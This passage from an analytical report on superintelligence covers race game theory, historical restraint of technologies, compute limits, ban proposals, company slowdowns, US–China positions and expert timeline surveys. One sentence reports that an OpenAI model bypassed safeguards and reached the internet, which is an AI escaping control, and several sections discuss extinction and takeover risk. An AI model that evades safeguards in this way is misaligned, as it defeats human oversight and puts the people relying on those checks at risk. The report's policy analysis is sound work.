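| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Building *dominates* here, meaning it is the better choice for A whatever B does. If B holds back, A gains 9 units by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 unit by building and 10 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both countries build and both end up worse off than if neither had.

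Superintelligence differs from an ordinary weapon if it might destroy the people who build it. Suppose that once anybody builds, there is a probability *p* that both countries lose everything. A country that builds alone can then expect

10 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*.

If both countries build, each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*. A country that holds back while its rival builds always loses ten units, either to the rival or in the disaster.

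| Chance of ruin | Build while the rival holds back (holding back gives 0) | Build while the rival builds (holding back gives −10) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | Build |
| 20% | 5 | −3 | Build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | Copy the rival |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | Hold back |

Whatever the other country does, each country does best to build if the chance of ruin is below 45% and to hold back if it is above 90%. In between, each does best to copy the other, so neither has a reason to switch if both hold back or if both build.

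Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If ruin means a loss of 1,000 units instead of ten, a country shouldn't start a race once the chance of ruin passes about 0.9%. But the threshold for joining a race stays at 90%, because holding back doesn't protect a country from its rival's disaster. Fear of extinction can therefore keep people from starting a race without being enough to make them leave one that is already under way.

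Joining can become the worse choice if a second project makes disaster more likely, perhaps because both sides rush. If one project brings a 10% chance of ruin and two bring 11%, a country can expect to lose 111 units by joining and 109 by holding back. The argument for joining depends on a second project adding almost nothing to the danger.

Many of the people involved take the risk seriously. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In Grace's original game, a player with that estimate should build. If ruin means a loss of 1,000 units, that player should never start a race, but should join one unless a second project adds to the risk.

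Verification also changes the game, because if each country can see the other's project early enough to match it, neither can expect to build alone. The choice is then between 0 for both if they hold back and −1 for both if they build, so even countries with no fear of ruin prefer to hold back. Monitoring has to be very good to achieve this by itself. Suppose a country that cheats is discovered in time with probability *d*. With no chance of ruin, it can expect 9(1 − *d*) − *d*, so cheating is better than holding back unless *d* is above 90%. With a 20% chance of ruin, the threshold falls to 63%, so countries that are somewhat afraid of ruin can rely on weaker inspections.

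Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, an AI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the benefit of one's own safety work reaches the rival. The best choice in this example is to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner's system safer is worth more than a chance to win with an unsafe one. Most people would probably say instead that this race is worth running. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, but they do show that calling a situation a race can leave out details that affect whether racing is the best choice.

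### Technologies that people have held back

Grace argues more broadly that the world develops only a small part of what it could. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody is known to have cloned a person. Countries with very different governments adopted similar rules on cloning and on editing babies' genes, largely without a treaty. When a scientist in China edited babies' genes, the authorities imprisoned him.

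Even valuable technologies can go undeveloped for a long time. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume.

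These cases are better evidence that people can delay a technology than that they can prevent it. The strep A trials resumed, and penicillin arrived eleven years late. Human cloning is the best example of lasting restraint, but the temptation was small. A country that cloned its best physicists would have to wait more than twenty years to see whether it had gained anything, while an AI company can start selling a better model as soon as it is ready.

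Weapons are a closer comparison because they offer an advantage over rivals. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Treaties, alliances and inspections did much to limit the spread, but only after the first bomb had been built, and the first superintelligence might matter more than any built later.

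The Soviet biological weapons programme is the standard example of failure. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit to the programme until 1992. The convention had no inspectors, so its members faced the game in the first table, in which a country can cheat with little fear of discovery.

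The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. In 2023, they confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But international investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention.

Governments have made little progress on restricting weapons that use AI. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), 128 states agreed in November 2026 to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Any one of them could block a treaty because the talks operate by consensus. A superintelligence treaty would need some of the same governments to agree.

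### Chips as a place to apply the brakes

AI training would be easier to inspect than work with germs, because a small laboratory can grow anthrax, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips, mainly in Taiwan. A data centre with 100,000 such chips is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a small city. Governments could limit how many chips anyone may use for training, and inspect data centres. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers prepare ways to verify such agreements, and work with data centre operators on options for pausing particular AI research.

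A fixed limit on chips becomes less effective over time because better algorithms reduce the computing that a given result requires. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and governments allow nobody more than 10,000. If the requirement falls threefold a year, which is roughly the recent rate, the limit stops working after a little over two years. To keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to lower it to about 40 chips after five years and to one or two after eight, which would mean regulating ordinary offices and perhaps homes.

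The limit would probably last longer than this calculation suggests. Many of the past gains in efficiency came from methods that work best in very large models, and researchers who can't train large models would find fewer such methods. If efficiency improved only 1.3-fold a year, the same limit would hold for almost nine years. On these figures, a fixed limit would delay superintelligence by a few years or perhaps a decade. A limit that governments keep lowering could delay it for much longer, but each reduction would affect more people and be harder to enforce.

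Governments could also try to control research on algorithms, but ideas are much harder to police than factories. In 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged to keep uranium research out of the journals so that it wouldn't help Germany. Two years later, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme.

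### Calls for a ban

The best-known appeal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can develop it safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among them and calls the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

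The organisers' polling, quoted in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. However, a poll like this doesn't measure how much people would give up for a ban. The prohibition would also end if scientists worked out how to build superintelligence safely and the public approved, in which case the signatories would have deliberately delayed it rather than prevented it.

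On 23 September 2026, American lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced it earlier that month. Also on 23 September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination that week. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions.

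A permanent ban in one country would stop superintelligence only if every other capable country also adopted one. It would also be hard to write. The statement's organisers describe superintelligence as a system that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Today's models are very uneven, so a ban that used this definition could allow a company to build a model that was far better than any person at AI research but still poor at legal work. By the time a system clearly met the definition, the ban would be too late. To work, a law would have to stop the research that leads to superintelligence, and many people would want that research for other reasons.

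### What the companies have done

During 2026 the debate moved from bans towards the speed of development. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

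According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, both leading companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed safeguards and got onto the internet. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues there that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people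 can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

A six-week delay is small compared with the recent change in speed. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could lose six weeks in a year and still make as much progress as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic also continued its smaller research projects during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

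A second measure in the essay could matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Such a rule would set a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop, which by Ord's theorem rules out a singularity, however large the gains. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most four generations a year. The rule would make a sudden arrival of superintelligence less likely, but it wouldn't prevent a gradual one or cover improvements made without training a new model.

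Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before each increase. If the first limit were low enough, it would prevent superintelligence in Bostrom's sense for as long as it held. But enforcing it would require measuring a system's intelligence against a human's, and there is no agreed scale for doing so.

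Critics think this is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei writes in his essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the United States stopped alone and Chinese companies kept their pace, it would lose its lead within a year. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

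### Washington and Beijing

The American government opposes anything like this. President Trump has said that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called superintelligence "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". His administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. The government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but it does so to stay ahead, and it allows some sales under licence.

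China's government has asked for more international coordination but has not called for a ban on superintelligence. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. At the same time, China's "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030.

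After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had agreed on something narrower, that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. The agreement doesn't limit how capable AI may become, but it does at least show that the leaders can discuss a shared danger while they compete.

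Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to slow both countries, because it could propose a mutual agreement and expect the United States to accept. Given Trump's position, the United States might not accept at present. But governments change their minds, and an accident that frightened both could quickly alter their view of *p*.

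### Who gains from calling it inevitable

People who build a dangerous technology have a motive to believe that somebody else would build it anyway. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it relieves those who believe it of responsibility. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote an essay titled *Superintelligence is Arriving*. The title suggests that superintelligence will come whatever people decide, but Wang also wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" if people were to stay in control.

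The belief that nobody can stop can also help make itself true. When each side does best by copying the other, what they expect of each other determines whether both build or both hold back. A company that tells the world nobody can stop therefore gives its rivals a reason to keep building. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint, that Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to raise standards there encourages other companies to race as well as to adopt better practices.

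A company can also benefit from talking about slowing down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or can check when training starts. Anthropic's shares had started trading eleven days before Amodei published the essay, and they rose 15.9% on the day he published it. The rise may have had other causes, since index funds had to buy the shares that day. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay itself is probably real.

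The claim of inevitability may still be true even if the people making it profit from it. Good and Vinge made versions of it decades before there was an AI industry with products to sell. But the self-interest is a reason to check the argument instead of taking a chief executive's word for it. Amodei's own essay gives some grounds for doubting the claim, because a company in a close race has just given up six weeks without anyone forcing it to.

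Grace also says that people who worry about AI often make the mistake of treating a delay as worthless because it can't last forever. Someone who thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 has good reason to care whether it arrives in 2080, even if they are sure that it will arrive.

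## What surveys of researchers show

Urban wrote that a huge part of the scientific community expected us to hit the tripwire sooner or later. His evidence was two polls of people with an interest in AI. Neither poll covered scientists in general or asked whether superintelligence would ever arrive.

Müller and Bostrom ran the larger poll in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) responded. To avoid arguments about what counts as "human-level", they asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a lower bar than Urban's AGI. Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.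 The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

The next question was about superintelligence, which the poll described as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. Supposing that HLMI existed, the median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years and a 75% chance of following within thirty. The four groups gave quite different answers:

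| Group | Answers | HLMI has a 50% chance by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

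People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers and were by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow. The most cited researchers put the chance at no more than 50%, even over thirty years. The 75% figure therefore depends a good deal on which groups answered.

The same problem is worse in Urban's other poll. The writer James Barrat asked people at an annual AGI conference when AGI would arrive. According to Wait But Why, 42% said by 2030, another 25% by 2050, another 20% by 2100, 10% later than that, and only 2% never. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to attend a conference about building it, so the 2% is almost no evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

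### How Urban got to 2060

Urban calculated the 2060 date for superintelligence himself; Müller and Bostrom didn't publish one. He guessed that their median respondent would have given even odds to a gap of 20 years between HLMI and superintelligence, added this to the 2040 date for HLMI, and called 2060 the median view among AI experts.

The guess of 20 years is reasonable, since the probability passes 50% after about 19 years if it rises in a straight line from 10% at two years to 75% at thirty. The mistake is adding the 20 years to 2040. Two medians add up to the median of the total only in special cases, such as when both forecasts are symmetric. Both of these forecasts are skewed towards later dates, because HLMI could arrive many decades after 2040 but not many decades before it, and a quarter of the probability is on superintelligence taking more than thirty years to follow or never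 following.

Someone who held the median view on every question would give superintelligence only a little over a 40% chance of arriving by 2060, and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2060s. This estimate assumes that the length of the gap between HLMI and superintelligence doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, and it spreads the probability evenly between the dates in the poll.

There may also be no respondent who gave both median answers. The median for each question can come from a different person, and someone who expects HLMI early may also expect superintelligence to follow quickly. The choice of group matters even more than the arithmetic. For the 100 most cited researchers, Urban's method gives 2050 + 30 = 2080.

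### How many researchers say "never"

The share of people who answer "never" is a better test of Urban's claim than a predicted date, because "not whether, but when" is compatible with any date.

Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" instead of naming a year, which could be as late as 5000. Seven people, or 4%, said that HLMI would never reach a 50% chance of existing. Another way to put this is that almost everybody thought it would probably exist one day. But 28 people, or 16.5%, said that it would never reach 90%, so about one in six saw more than a 10% chance that it would never come at all. (The averages leave these answers out. Counting them as later than any year would push the 2075 date back.)

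This is decent support for the claim about HLMI, but the claim about superintelligence also depends on how likely HLMI is to lead to it. The median respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2075 and superintelligence a 75% chance within thirty years of that. Together, these estimates imply at least a 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%, chance of superintelligence by 2105. For the most cited researchers, the same calculation gives at least 45% by 2100. Neither figure includes arrival after those dates, so a respondent with these views could still be nearly certain that superintelligence will eventually arrive, but the poll had no question about that.

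Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked about superintelligence directly. In March 2016 he polled the fellows of AAAI, the main scientific society for AI research, using Bostrom's definition. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of the 193 fellows answered. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

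Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts weren't worried. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had designed the poll badly and misread it, and that its results were similar to Müller and Bostrom's. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, which was Bostrom's institute and where Dafoe was an associate, Etzioni answered constructively and apologised. The two polls are compatible, at least on dates. In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041, so anyone who shared Urban's estimate of 2060 would have chosen that answer. Russell, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for years, chose it too.

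Three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually, which supports the claim that many researchers do. But the 25% who rejected it are hard to dismiss, because the fellows are a distinguished group. The poll had no option for giving a probability, so we can't tell whether they thought superintelligence was impossible or merely unlikely.

Some other polls have offered a similar choice. Müller and Bostrom obtained one set of results from AI@50, a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the most recent poll, of 103 researchers, by the news site Cybernews in October 2026.

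| Poll | What will never happen | Share who said so |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 50% chance of existing | 4% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 90% chance of existing | 16.5% |
| AAAI fellows, 2016 | Superintelligence | 25% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | AGI | 4% |

The questions are too different to show a trend. *Every aspect* of human intelligence might include a sense of humour, which a machine wouldn't need to do most people's jobs. The Cybernews figure also comes from only four people, in a small poll run by a news outlet.

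In that poll, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods are enough. AAAI surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and about 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Much like Yann LeCun, this majority doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI, but news reports sometimes treat the result as a rejection of AGI itself.

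The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, runs a regular panel of AI experts called LEAP. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that, at some point before 2100, most panel members will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An 80% chance of that this century is high, but the remaining 20% is more doubt than "when, not whether" allows.

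The wording about agreement also matters, because a forecast that most experts will *say* something has happened isn't quite a forecast that it will happen. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists, so a panel might argue for years after AGI arrives about whether it has. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier LEAP report after critics found an error in how it had handled this kind of question, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

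Like Müller and Bostrom's survey, the largest later surveys told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, which rules out most of what Chalmers called defeaters. It isn't clear whether a deliberate ban would count as a disruption, so respondents had to decide for themselves, and their answers don't measure how likely people are to keep developing AI. Researchers also disagree about whether AI development should speed up. When AI Impacts asked them in late 2024 which global pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

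### Fewer expect it to be sudden

Belief in a sudden takeoff seems much less common. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 10%.

AI Impacts has asked about this in a series of surveys that Grace leads. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which 352 machine learning researchers answered in 2016. Their median estimate was again a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

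The information scientist Winikoff (2017) used this survey to argue that superintelligence isn't worth worrying about. He quoted its conclusion that explosive progress after HLMI is "possible but improbable", and ended his article: "Who believes in superintelligence? Generally not the experts." But the experts' doubts were about a fast takeoff. They had been asked about the two years after HLMI, and someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance in that time may well give it a 90% chance within fifty years. Urban had also gone beyond the evidence when he used a survey about HLMI to support a claim about superintelligence.

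People are more open to a fast takeoff when someone explains the mechanism. The 2022 survey described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly right. That answer is consistent with the 10% estimate, because technology could advance ten times as fast without machines becoming vastly better than people at everything within two years.

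Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* because polls don't explain why people disagree about the loop. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits.

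Most of them expected AI to become a very good programmer first, which would already give it most of the skills of an AI researcher. Only one or two of the 25 rejected recursive self-improvement altogether (the paper gives both numbers). Yet 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested the following year failed in much this way, doing good engineering but showing poor judgement.

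The clearest division was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles, some requiring new concepts to overcome. Company researchers said they had watched objection after objection turn out to be wrong. They also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss such scenarios, whereas one PhD student said people who raise the subject at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

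Either group could be biased. Company researchers see new systems before anyone else, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics have less to gain from exaggeration, but some admitted they had hardly thought about the question. I don't think anyone can settle this by counting how many researchers hold each view, especially among only 25 people.

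The sample also favours people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 interviewees through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, although they did ask for people who might disagree. Field alone devised the categories for the analysis, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts. So the study is more useful as a record of people's reasons than as evidence of how many AI researchers share the view, held by 20 of the 25, that automated AI research is one of the most severe and urgent risks.

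### Dates depend on the wording

The four AI Impacts surveys used nearly identical questions, so they are the best evidence of how expectations have changed. In these surveys, *HLMI* means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much stricter definition than in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Some respondents instead estimate when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

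*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round. The latest results came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The table shows the dates by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Year of the answers | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
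|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but in the latest round it is 56 years later. No respondent has to be inconsistent, because the survey randomly assigns the two questions to different people. Random assignment also means that the gap comes from the questions, not from a difference between two kinds of researcher. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording may explain part of it.

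The same population of researchers expects the change in 2042 when asked about tasks and in 2098 when asked about occupations, perhaps because people asked about occupations picture a nurse or a judge, while people asked about tasks picture the kind of thing computers already do. The form of the question has a smaller effect. Asking for the probability by a fixed year produces later dates than asking for the year at which the probability reaches a fixed level.

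Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, since the wording of the questions has hardly changed. Both dates moved sharply earlier between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, and again by the end of 2024. On the question about tasks, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. But even the latest round shows what researchers thought almost two years ago, before nearly all the 2025 and 2026 results described in this report.

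The LEAP panel was more recent, and its experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave 2047. These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. With an 80% chance of that, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and AGI would become more likely than not some years later.

### Who answers, and how good they are at forecasting

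People who find a survey's subject silly may not bother to answer it. Hubert Dreyfus, a main speaker at the conference on the philosophy of AI, refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire" and said that even writing it was a waste of time. To find out whether many others felt the same way, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, but only three responded. Two of them expected HLMI earlier than their group's median and one expected it later, but three responses are too few to settle the question.

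AI Impacts makes more effort to prevent this. It writes to everyone it can reach who has published in a set of leading journals and conferences, pays respondents (about $50 each in 2023), and describes the subject only as the future of AI progress. But only 15% answered in 2023 and 10% in the latest round. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that enthusiasts can't be distorting the results much, since only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. But her checks mostly concern the questions about human extinction, and the answers about dates could have a different bias.

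There are some signs that who answers the surveys makes the forecast dates too late. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to answer, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner. In 2016, Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Portfolio adds that the latest round probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for names. If company researchers in general are as optimistic about progress as the ones Field and colleagues met, including more of them would bring the dates forward. In a separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the 296 respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had fewer citations.

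A representative sample could still be wrong, because being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress. Experts have recently underestimated how fast AI improves. In one LEAP survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, AI experts gave less than a 10% chance, and superforecasters an even smaller one, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

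This doesn't mean everyone should simply move their dates for superintelligence forward. Forecasts about a test concern something already defined and measured, and they usually cover only the next few years.

Over longer periods, experts have often made the opposite mistake and expected AI too soon. Müller and Bostrom cite a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, at least one in six of whom expected computers to reach the intelligence of an adult human within twenty years. They also note that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Grace sees little reason to think that the forecasts in her surveys are highly reliable. She thinks they are still worth having, because governments have to make decisions that depend on the future of AI, and without a survey they would rely on the guesses of whichever people they happened to consult.
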